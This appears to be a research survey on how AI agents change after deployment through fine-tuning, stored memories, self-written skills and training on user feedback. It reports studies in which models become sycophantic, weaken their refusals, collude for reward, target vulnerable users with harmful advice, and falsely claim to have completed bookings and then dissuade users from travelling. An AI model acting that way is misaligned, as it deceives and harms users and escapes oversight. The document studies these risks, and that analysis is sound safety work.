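The formula assumes that the evening character training affects the part of the model that has drifted. If a coding agent has learned from its work to hide failures only when nobody can check, and the character training consists of conversations about honesty, c could be 20% in conversation but close to zero in unchecked work. A convincing test would therefore alternate work and character training for many rounds, then measure the agent's choices in situations that the character training never covered.

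Frequent correction also has a price, because safety training can itself cause forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, call the resulting loss of general ability the alignment tax and try to reduce it by changing each training step. They estimate which directions in the weights matter for general ability, using gradients from a small set of ordinary tasks. If the columns of U represent those directions and g is the gradient from the safety examples, the model trains on

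g − U(Uᵀg)

This removes the part of the step that would interfere with the sampled abilities. In a two-stage safety training pipeline, the change raised the average gain across safety and general tests from 34% to 43% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 20% to 33% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The calculation holds only for small steps, so developers need to re-estimate the directions regularly. A developer could also try the reverse, protecting the directions that matter for honesty while the model learns a new job.

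### From a few updates to months of them

Nearly all these experiments used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and most applied only a few rounds of training. A frontier agent that learned every night would go through about 180 updates in six months. Suppose each update preserved 99% of the model's remaining alignment, on whatever scale the developer used. The model would still have 96% of its original alignment after four updates, so a study that short would probably find no problem, but it would have only 16% after 180.

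Real drift may not be that regular. Research that Bach and colleagues build on found that a model stays safe while its weights remain within a certain region around their aligned values, called a safety basin, and that safety collapses abruptly at the edge. Passing a long series of refusal tests would then be weak evidence that the model will stay safe after the next update, unless the developer also measured how close the model was to the edge, which VISAGE is meant to estimate.

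Updating a larger model could be safer or riskier than updating a small one. A larger network has more room for new learning, so its updates may interfere less with one another, and a company can test each version and go back to an earlier one. But a larger model may generalise more from a few bad examples. A working agent's training data would also come from its own attempts at real tasks, which nobody has screened as carefully as a public collection of harmless instructions. Betley and colleagues found their effect in a model that was commercially important at the time, so the risk isn't limited to small models.

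The small studies are good evidence that an update can damage a model's restraints while its skills improve, because the mechanism doesn't depend on the model being small. However, they don't reliably show the rate of damage, which a developer would need to know to decide how often to retest an agent that learns every night.

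## Experiments with memories and skills that agents write for themselves

An agent can also learn while its weights stay fixed, by saving notes, procedures and code and reading them back in later tasks. But in one large benchmark, agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills. Stored experience can also weaken an agent's refusals and lead it to learn shortcuts that harm the people it serves. Most of these changes look like new habits or beliefs rather than new values.

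### The skill-accumulation loop

The agent repeats a loop in which it chooses a task, tries it, checks the result, stores a procedure that worked, and retrieves that procedure when it is useful for a later task. The historical example is *Voyager* (2023), an agent that uses the language model GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft.

Voyager prompts GPT-4 to propose a task that suits its surroundings and the items it is carrying. GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, and a component called the critic checks whether it succeeded. (This critic judges finished attempts, whereas the critic in Byrnes's account of the brain estimates future reward.) If the attempt failed, Voyager tries again with the critic's feedback, and if it succeeded, Voyager saves the program in its skill library. For each new task, an older model, GPT-3.5, writes a general suggestion for solving it, and Voyager uses that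 suggestion and feedback from the game to search the library. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which extends the system to images, explains that stored programs can also become parts of larger ones. For example, a program that makes a wooden pickaxe could become part of one that mines stone.

Later systems kept the loop but changed some of its steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) and *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describe most of the systems in the table, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent.

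| System | Step | What it does differently from Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| SEAgent, which operates a computer | Choosing | Concentrates on what caused its recent failures and sets itself harder tasks as it improves |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Trying | Changes its own tools while it works on a task |
| AgentNet | Storing | Keeps failed attempts as well as successful ones |
| SE-Agent, which writes code | Storing | Distils general strategies from past attempts |
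| Memory-R1 | Storing | Learns through reinforcement learning when to add, update or delete a memory |
| MemR³ | Retrieving | Reasons about what it has found and refines its search |

Voyager can add to its library, but it can't change the program that runs the loop. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of versions of itself and picks some as parents, each of which produces a modified version. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version relies on tests instead of proof, so an edit that raised test scores without improving the agent could survive as easily as one that made it better.

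The rules for keeping versions and choosing parents are fixed, so the agent can't rewrite the process that selects it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, removed that limit by making the modification procedure editable.

### Skills written by people and by agents

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, measured how much skills help. A skill here is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, templates or worked examples. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, cybersecurity and natural science, with and without human-written skills. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

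For three of the combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task, then use only those skills. The last column of the table is derived from the differences they report.

| Scaffold and model | No skills | Skills written by people | Skills written by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
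| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The records of these attempts suggest three reasons: some agents never found the skills they had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some skills contained mistakes stated with confidence.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a smaller drop in an earlier edition of the benchmark, where agents with self-written skills scored an average of 1.3 points lower than agents with no skills. The difference between editions doesn't show that agents have become worse at writing skills, because the tasks and the models both changed.

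The experiment also leaves out testing, the most useful part of the loop. Voyager saves a program only after trying it and checking that it works, while the agents in SkillsBench wrote down what they expected to work. They also lacked the experience that people usually draw on when they write skills for a benchmark. The result is good evidence that a model can't improve itself much by writing out what it already knows, but it provides little evidence about skills that agents have tried and checked.

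Another problem is that the agent has to find the right skill in a large library. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) gave agents 84 of the SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. Performance dropped substantially when agents had to decide which skills to load, and again when they had to pick out the human-written skills from among irrelevant ones. In the hardest conditions, they searched a collection of 34,000 skills. An agent that keeps every skill it writes will eventually have the same problem with its own library.

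### Whether the gains build up

It is unclear whether the gains from self-written skills build on one another or level off. A bigger library gives the agent more to build with, but a new skill inherits the faults of the skills it uses. If each stored skill has a 95% chance of being correct and the faults are independent, a new skill that uses three of them has an 86% chance of relying only on correct ones, and one that uses ten has a 60% chance. Testing the new skill as a whole can catch some of these faults, so long-run progress probably depends at least as much on the quality of the tests as on the size of the library.

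Published scores don't settle the question, because researchers have used different versions of the same benchmark. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that only 79 of its 87 SkillsBench tasks were among the 86 that an earlier system, SkillRevise, used, and some of those 79 had changed. A better score in the later paper could therefore come from easier tasks. A more informative experiment would follow one agent through hundreds of tasks, test it regularly on a fixed set of new ones, and compare it with a copy that has no library.

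### Who chooses the tasks

GPT-4 chooses Voyager's tasks, but people wrote the prompt that guides its choices. The prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. The Voyager paper describes this arrangement as fostering "curiosity-driven intrinsic motivation".

In a brain-like AGI, by contrast, curiosity would have to come from the reward function if, as Byrnes argues, every desire does. The function might, for instance, reward discovering something that improves the world model. The critic would learn which activities tend to lead to discoveries, and the AGI would seek out those activities whether or not anyone had asked it to. Over the years, its interests could come to depend on what it had happened to enjoy exploring.

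Voyager explores because GPT-4 is prompted to propose new tasks and can draw on its training on human text to suggest sensible ones. Voyager receives no reward for discoveries. Someone could switch it to farming or building walls immediately by rewriting the prompt. Voyager can do more as its skill library grows, but nothing in the design increases its tendency to explore.

The Absolute-Zero system comes closer to curiosity. Shao and colleagues describe a single model that alternates between proposing coding tasks it can learn from and solving them, updating its weights as it trains. Its training therefore depends on which problems are instructive for it, but people chose coding as the subject and designed the training procedure.

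### Memories that weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for unintended harm that results from an agent's self-improvement. They looked for it in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the way a system arranges its calls to a model and combines the answers). In the weight experiments, every model that had trained on tasks it generated itself became less safe, much as models do after ordinary fine-tuning.

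The memory experiments did not change the model weights. In one, SE-Agent ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and drawing strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put these strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful code.

| Condition | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 99.4% | 0.6% |
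| With the strategies | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| With the strategies and an instruction to treat them only as a reference | 66.9% | 13.1% |

Strategies for fixing bugs don't obviously suggest to an agent that harmful code is acceptable. The strategies may have put the agent in the habit of solving whatever coding problem came next, or a long stretch of technical text may have distracted it from the harm in the request. Repeating the test with neutral text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

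Another experiment used AgentNet's memory system, which inserts records of past cases into the prompt. The researchers wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history in which a simple tactic had earned good feedback, followed by a request for which that tactic was wrong. In one medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

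Models harmed the interests of users or the business in 71.8% of these cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Telling the models to use the memories only as a reference lowered the average to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the misleading histories themselves, so the percentages measure how strongly a bad memory can affect an agent, but not how often an agent would form one.

A longer simulation suggests how this could happen. An agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50, so a developer who tested it then would have seen nothing wrong, but at round 60 it was much worse. Shortly before round 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds bring high ratings.

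### Tools and workflows

Tools that agents save for later use can contain mistakes. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in a pair led the agent to write a tool, for example one that unpacks an archive. The second gave the tool a possibly dangerous input, such as an archive that might contain a path to a sensitive system file. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In 34.5% of the second tasks, the tool had a security flaw, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without the necessary checks.

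A model that writes an insecure tool would probably write much the same code if it had no library, so these figures don't show that experience made the agents more careless. But once the tool is stored, its flaw recurs every time the agent reuses it.

Agents also did badly at spotting malicious code in tools from the internet. The researchers hid such code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When the researchers told the same model to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69%, so most of its earlier failures came from not checking.

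In the workflow experiment, the system refused far fewer harmful requests even though the model did not change. AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, improved a coding system built around Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds. The best workflow it found generates three answers and combines them. The refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

Simple selection could account for most of this. Suppose that the combining step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The system then refuses only if all three attempts are refusals, and if these are independent the probability is

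0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

which is close to the 5.6% that the researchers measured. Attempts by the same model are never fully independent, so the match may be partly luck. But the calculation shows how a whole system can lose most of its restraint while the model inside it refuses as often as before.

### The alignment tipping process

Memory can also undo a preference that a developer deliberately trained. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Alignment Tipping Process* how an agent could give up such a preference after seeing that acting against it is rewarded. In their experiments, the agent's past decisions and rewards go into its prompt, and its weights stay fixed.

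In the first experiment, the preference was to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained one with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and the other with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. Each version then worked through up to five easy problems before attempting hard ones.

| Model | Tool use on hard problems, before and after five easy ones | Accuracy on hard problems, before and after |
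|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% → 47.1% | 32.5% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% → 24.8% | 54.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% → 28.7% | 62.4% → 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% → 17.2% | 59.2% → 45.2% |

The rewards made it sensible to skip the tool on easy problems. Using it reduced the reward by 0.5 units more than reasoning directly did, while a correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using if it raised the chance of success by at least 42 percentage points on an easy problem, but only 10 on a hard one. The models mistakenly applied a good policy for easy problems to hard ones. Calling this bad habit a loss of alignment stretches the term, since the trained preference was about how to do mathematics.

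The second experiment is closer to a conflict of norms. Eight agents played a game over three rounds, and in each round every agent decided whether to collude. Colluders' capital grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Every agent could see what the others had done in earlier rounds.

When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion rates rose over later rounds when success required two or four colluders, but early failures discouraged further attempts when it required six or eight.

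An agent needs at least a 50% chance of success for collusion to pay on average, since

1.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1

If an agent expects each of the other seven to collude at the rate it has just seen, its chance of finding the three partners it needs is about 87% at the DPO rate and 48% at the GRPO rate. The agents could have behaved as they did without coming to value collusion. Learning whether collusion works would be enough to move them toward or away from it.

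### Where the figure of 1,000 interactions comes from

In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026), Chu credits Lam and colleagues with simulations in which an agent's behaviour diverges significantly after about 1,000 interactions. Chu adds that this figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Lam and colleagues propose a design for keeping memory accurate and list hypotheses for other researchers to test. Their paper contains no such simulation or figure, but it does include a simple bound on semantic drift, the distortion that builds up as an agent repeatedly summarises its own notes. In their example, a user's liking for mildly spicy food becomes a love of very spicy food, and the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.

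If each update adds an error of at most ε, the total after T updates is at most

T · ε

If the system corrects its memory against an unedited record every N updates, the error that builds up between corrections is at most N · ε, plus whatever the correction misses. With ε at 0.001, the limit after 1,000 updates is 1 without corrections, and about 0.05 with a correction every 50 updates. These are upper limits on how far the notes can stray from the facts, and can't be used to predict when an agent's behaviour will change.

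Lam and colleagues do cite a simulation study, Abhinav Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026). Across its 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and semantic drift had affected nearly half of the agents by 600 interactions. Chu may have confused the two papers, though this is a guess. Both figures come from the simulation rather than from observing agents at work, so they depend on what it assumes about how agents change.

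No single number of rounds is likely to fit all agents. The customer service agent went wrong after one misleading success, which could have come early or late.

### Values, beliefs and what deletion restores

The customer service agent may have changed only its belief about what earns a high rating, or it may have acquired a habit of giving refunds or started to favour customers over the business. Researchers could distinguish these by telling it that unjustified refunds now lower its rating. If only its belief had changed, it would stop giving them. If it continued, they could check how it handles discounts and warranty claims. A habit would probably be limited to refunds, while a new preference for customers would affect all three.

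The agent still gets a grade for value drift, even though a belief caused the change, because the test is based on behaviour. It now settles a conflict between its employer and a customer differently, and nobody chose that. SE-Agent is a more worrying case because its experience fixing bugs changed how it handled a different kind of task, requests for harmful code. Neither case shows an agent acquiring a new long-term aim.

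Deleting all of an agent's memories restores its original behaviour if the weights are fixed and the memory system only adds text to the prompt, because the agent then receives the same input as one that never had memories. The researchers measured an unsafe rate of zero in agents without memory, so complete deletion should bring the rate back to zero. Partial deletion may not restore the original behaviour. If the weights have been updated, even complete deletion is not guaranteed to restore it.

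Deleting everything would also remove the useful things the agent had learned, so a developer would normally want to remove only the bad entry, but that may not be enough. Suppose Tally notes that it should run the slow tests only on request, then saves a script that skips them. Deleting the note leaves the script in place, and Tally may later read the script and write the same note again. A developer would need a record of which notes and scripts came from which experiences.

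The design that Lam and colleagues propose would provide part of this, because it keeps an unedited log of events alongside the agent's working memory. It also rejects new memories that contradict established facts. But a check for accuracy would accept the memory that misled the customer service agent, because that memory was true. The customer did get a refund and did give a high rating.

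## Copies of one model adapted to different users

Two companies that start using Tally on the same day get identical agents. A year later each agent has its own notes, and the two may answer the same question differently. Chatbots with a memory can diverge in the same way on a larger scale, because millions of people use one model and it stores different information from each of them. In most experiments, a model that has information about its user agrees with that user more, including when it should object. Training on users' approval is riskier, because a model can learn to mislead a few susceptible people while treating everyone else well.

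### How copies come to differ

The mildest way to adapt a copy is to store facts and preferences, such as a user's diet or dislike of long answers, and put them in the context window. The context window can also hold a long history of the user's earlier conversations with the copy. A personality file describes who the copy should be, including its name, manner and aims. A per-user adapter, such as a LoRA, is a small set of added weights that the developer loads only for that user. Reinforcement learning on one user's feedback rewards the copy for whatever that user approves of, and can change either an adapter or the main weights.

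| Method | How far it can move behaviour | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored facts and preferences | Mostly on subjects the entries mention | Delete the entry |
| Long shared history | Manner and assumptions across many subjects | Start afresh, which also loses the useful parts |
| Personality file | Most of what the copy says, within limits the model's training sets | Replace the file, unless someone has copied it elsewhere |
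| Per-user adapter | Habits and refusals as well as manner | Switch off the whole adapter, since nobody can pick out one lesson |
| Reinforcement learning on one user's feedback | Furthest, because training keeps searching for whatever earns approval | Go back to a saved version and lose everything learned since |

The ranking by reach is approximate. One stored sentence can change an answer more than the conversation it came from, and a careful developer could keep an adapter's effect small. The ranking by reversibility is more certain, because people can read and edit the first three but not the last two.

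### Measuring the differences

The direct way to measure how far copies have diverged is to give them all the same questions and compare the answers. Many differences are harmless, such as shorter replies for one user and jokes for another, so the questions should have the same right answer for everyone. *PersistBench* (2026) makes the same distinction when it defines memory-induced sycophancy as a stored belief or trait of the user changing an answer that should have been neutral and factual.

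Suppose a developer has 10,000 copies of a model, and the original endorses a certain false claim 10% of the time. After a year, 98% of the copies still endorse it 10% of the time, but the other 2% endorse it 90% of the time. The average is

0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%

Two hundred people now have a copy that nearly always tells them something false, even though a rise of 1.6 points looks like noise. Reporting results separately for each copy would expose the problem. If every copy answered 20 questions of this kind, an ordinary copy would get about 2 wrong and an affected one about 18, so the two groups' scores would hardly ever overlap.

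Testing a sample of copies saves money but can miss every affected copy. A random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of doing so, and the developer would need to test 149 copies to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected copy. The test also requires access to users' private memories. An evaluator could invent memories instead, but *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that it is hard to fake the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use.

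### What memory does to agreement

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design with real people. For two weeks, 38 American students used a study chatbot for their everyday questions, asking an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on the same ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's context. The conflicts were adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

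| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with the student's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

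A memory profile is a language model's summary of the conversations. It contains less information than the full conversations, but in three of the models it had a much larger effect than they did. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain part of the difference. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the user, so some of its change came from length alone.

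Jain and colleagues also asked two models to explain political topics and had the students rate how well each explanation matched their own views. Context improved the match only when the model had guessed the student's politics correctly, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

Summaries also did more than full conversations in a test of commercial memory systems. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked a model a question on which that belief leads to the wrong answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

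| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens. Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and discard the assistant's objection. In their other results, which fit this explanation, memory strengthened whatever the user had said last, whether true or false. Making the assistant in the conversation critical rather than supportive hardly changed the rate with Mem0, but when the user also admitted the mistake, the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When users held correct beliefs, memories turned 72% to 87% of the model's wrong moral answers into right ones.

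The moral figures are harder to interpret than the scientific ones because a model given the statement "the user thinks this is acceptable" may treat it as a request to answer by the user's standards. The conversations were also synthetic. The researchers work for Writer, an AI vendor, and propose their own improvements to memory systems.

The largest of these studies, Meta's *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), gave 14 models 3,298 messages written in the voice of invented users. It counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a claim that called for correction. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

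A profile of a different user had little effect, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. So the increase depended on whether the profile matched the message. Copies are therefore likely to differ most on questions close to their own user's life, and a developer who gave all of them a general knowledge test might find no difference. A better test would use questions written for each user and put all of them to every copy.

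The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any profile, they agreed with 34% of messages from such people and 14% of messages that invited criticism. A user who discourages objections would get a more agreeable copy from the start, and would probably fill its memory with unchallenged claims.

The three studies reach different conclusions about how serious the problem is, partly because they tested different kinds of memory content. Meta's profiles describe a person, while Writer's memories can contain the belief that the question tests. The first kind could have little effect on a model even if the second kind changes its answers. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's wrong moral answer 1.6% of the time with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0, although profiles had little effect on the closely related Opus 4.6.

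*OP-Bench* (2026) includes cases where an agent confirms a shared memory it never stored, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) covers agents that rely on an old belief or decision when the task needs current information. These studies compare answers with and without a given context, but none follows copies for months to see whether the gap keeps growing.

### Training on a user's approval

Unlike memory, which changes a model's input, training on feedback changes how the model responds to the same input. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round the model talked to simulated users, who gave its answers a thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made approved answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

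In one setting, users told the model about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them. It still scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The numbers in the 11.6% example are invented, but this experiment produced the same pattern. Users in effect had different agents, although the model had a single set of weights.

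Attempts to fix the harmful behaviour sometimes hid it. Adding general safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. In another setting, the model's booking tool failed, and the model learned to claim to have booked the trip. When a second model filtered these false claims out of the training data, the first model learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather. The first model's written reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user, even though the training had not included written reasoning.

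Language models played all the users, and the researchers decided which ones would reward bad advice, so the 2% is not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. The experiment shows that a model can learn to give bad advice to a small group of users if the context identifies them. Williams and colleagues expect per-user adapters to make the effect worse. A copy adapted to a susceptible person would serve only that person, so it wouldn't need to distinguish them from other users.

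*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent's weights while people use it. A judge model rates each reply as good, bad or neither, based on the user's next message. If that message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a hint. The system works out how the agent would have answered with the hint, and trains the agent to answer that way without it. When there are several possible hints, the system picks the one that changes the agent's likely answer least, which keeps each update small and the training stable.

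The test of the system used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and three simulated users. A student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written and objected to bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The first message of each session never mentioned these preferences, so the agent had to have learned them in earlier sessions. The measure was the number of sessions until the agent's first reply satisfied the user three times in a row.

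| Method | Student, own copy | Student, model shared by all three | Average of three users, own copies | Average of three users, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the weights | 19.2 | 11.6 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Mem0 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee, another memory system | 15.6 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 14.9 |

When each user had a separate copy, training the weights was no faster on average than keeping notes, and for the student it was slower. Training was faster only when all three users shared one model. This gives developers a reason to pool feedback, which lets one person's wishes shape the agent that others use. The shared model learned both to disguise the student's homework and to grade it for the teaching assistant.

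The agent got better at hiding the use of AI, but the measured change was a plainer style. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the agent would lie if the teacher asked who had done the work, or whether it became more willing to help with other kinds of cheating. The score didn't measure honesty, so the results can't show whether the training affected it.

### Spiral personas

The best-known field evidence is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), which describes mystical chatbot characters that claimed to have awakened and talked obsessively about spirals and recursion. They got users to post "seeds", prompts for bringing out similar characters in other chats. Some users also saved "spores", files that define one particular character so that it can return later or move to another company's model. A spore is in effect a personality file, and such files can be hard to remove because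 deleting one copy doesn't affect the others.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise in early April. Most began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI was updating that spring. Lopez thinks a March 27 model update is a more likely cause than the new feature many users credited, which let ChatGPT remember past chats. OpenAI released that feature on April 10, after the rise had started. If she is right, memory may have kept the characters going but not created them.

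She collected the cases by hand, reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts. This method finds people who post in public, and promoting the character in public is part of the behaviour she describes. It misses users who had a similar experience and told nobody, and those who saw a seed and ignored it. She had few full transcripts, so she often couldn't tell whether the user or the model had introduced an idea. She lists drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group she couldn't measure how much each one raises the risk.

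An average could easily hide such cases. Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million. If 1,000 of the accounts she looked at were real cases, they would be about 5 in every million users. The true number could be far higher, but even a hundred times as many would be only about 0.05% of users.

A commenter also disputed the description of these characters as parasites, arguing that users who believe they are helping a conscious being in distress have an ordinary reason to spread its messages. The commenter added that an account that ignores these beliefs can't predict which messages will spread. Lopez replied that users' good motives don't settle whether the relationship harms them. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, uses the comparison to parasites to generate predictions to test. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is a pattern that happens to perpetuate itself, usually without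 malice.

These copies became more alike. People with very different interests ended up with characters that used the same symbols and themes. Some users were upset to find that others had "their" insights, which suggests that they hadn't knowingly copied those insights. Shared training would explain the similarity if a certain kind of conversation tends to lead the model to the same character. But seeds were circulating on the same forums, so contact between users could also explain part of it.

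### Whether a shared origin holds copies together

On Byrnes's account, people have broadly similar innate drives, and so share most of a reward function, but they have different experiences and grow apart. Copies of a model that are each trained on their own user's feedback have different reward functions, because users approve of different things, but they share a very large amount of early experience from the pretraining text. Pretraining is therefore more like a shared upbringing than a shared set of drives.

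If copies differ only in their notes, their weights are identical, so their shared training keeps its full effect. If further training has changed the weights, each user's reward has raised or lowered the original model's odds of a behaviour. Suppose one user's approval multiplies those odds by 20 and another's disapproval divides them by 20. If the original model showed the behaviour half the time, the first copy now shows it 95% of the time and the second 5%. If the original showed it once in a million times, the first copy shows it about 20 times in a million and the second about once in 20 million. The shared origin therefore keeps copies similar on behaviours that were extremely rare in the original, but lets them diverge on behaviours that were about as likely as not.

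This protection weakens when training runs in rounds that each start from the previous round's model. If each of five rounds multiplied the odds of a behaviour by 20, the odds would rise by a factor of 3.2 million, and a one-in-a-million behaviour would then occur 76% of the time. In real training, the behaviour would first have to occur by chance, but in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model that had behaved almost entirely well learned harmful habits within a few rounds.

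A developer could imitate innate drives more closely by adding the same reward to every copy's training, such as a check for honesty that counts alongside the user's approval. This shared reward would keep influencing each copy for as long as it learned. How similar the copies stayed would depend on whether the check could detect dishonesty that the user liked. In the booking experiment, the filter caught the lies but missed the discouragement that replaced them.

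## Deployed products: what changes after release, and on what signal

Most companies that sell language-model agents stop training a model before they release it, and afterwards only its notes about each user change. But in 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, retrained its agent on customers' reactions several times a day. OpenAI had already used a similar signal, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o after training on users' approval helped make the model flatter them.

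### What freezing a model provides

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers train a language model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing keeps the evaluation informative. When a government institute tests a frozen model for help with biological weapons, the results apply to the weights that customers will use, and they stay valid until the developer releases new ones. Freezing also makes failures easier to trace and correct, because investigators can rerun the version that caused harm and the developer can go back to an earlier one.

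Not updating a model after every piece of feedback also protects it from its users. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, bad actors could easily make a constantly updating model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training after enough updates.

How well pre-release test results still apply after release depends on what changes in the product. Let f_θ(x) be the output that a model with weights θ gives to input x. Evaluators measure f_θ(x) on a set of test inputs, and if the model is frozen and has no memory, customers use the same function f_θ.

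If only memory changes after release, the agent keeps the tested weights, but its behaviour also depends on what it has stored. Deleting the stored content restores the tested behaviour. However, evaluators have seen few of the possible memory contents, and some have large effects, as when SE-Agent's bug-fixing strategies weakened its refusals.

If the weights change on a schedule, every release is a new frozen model, and the boundary is as reliable as the tests the developer runs between releases. A company that releases a model twice a year can give outside experts weeks to examine it, but one that releases a model every five hours has to rely mostly on automatic tests.

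If the weights change continuously, an evaluation report would describe a past version of the model by the time it was finished, while customers would be using the current one. Nobody could say exactly when one version ended and the next began.

### Memory that the product writes for itself

In 2024 ChatGPT kept a list of saved facts about each user. The list often went stale, and its entries could contradict one another. OpenAI added a background process called dreaming in 2025 and began to release a new version, Dreaming V3, to paying users in the United States in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now writes a prose profile of each user, divided into subjects such as work, hobbies and travel, and updates it without being asked. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* (2026) reports that users can read and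 correct the profile in their settings.

OpenAI evaluates this memory on whether ChatGPT carries useful context into later chats, follows preferences such as a vegetarian diet, and keeps track of time, so that it stops treating a birthday party as upcoming once the date has passed. A memory profile could do well on all three and still make ChatGPT agree with its user too readily. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles had this effect on several models. OpenAI may test for this separately.

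Anthropic's dreaming process also revises Claude's notes between sessions. Meta says the "active memory" of its Muse Wonder models lets them carry what matters to a user across conversations, according to Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can load skills, which are folders of instructions, so editing a skill can change how these coding agents behave on a task.

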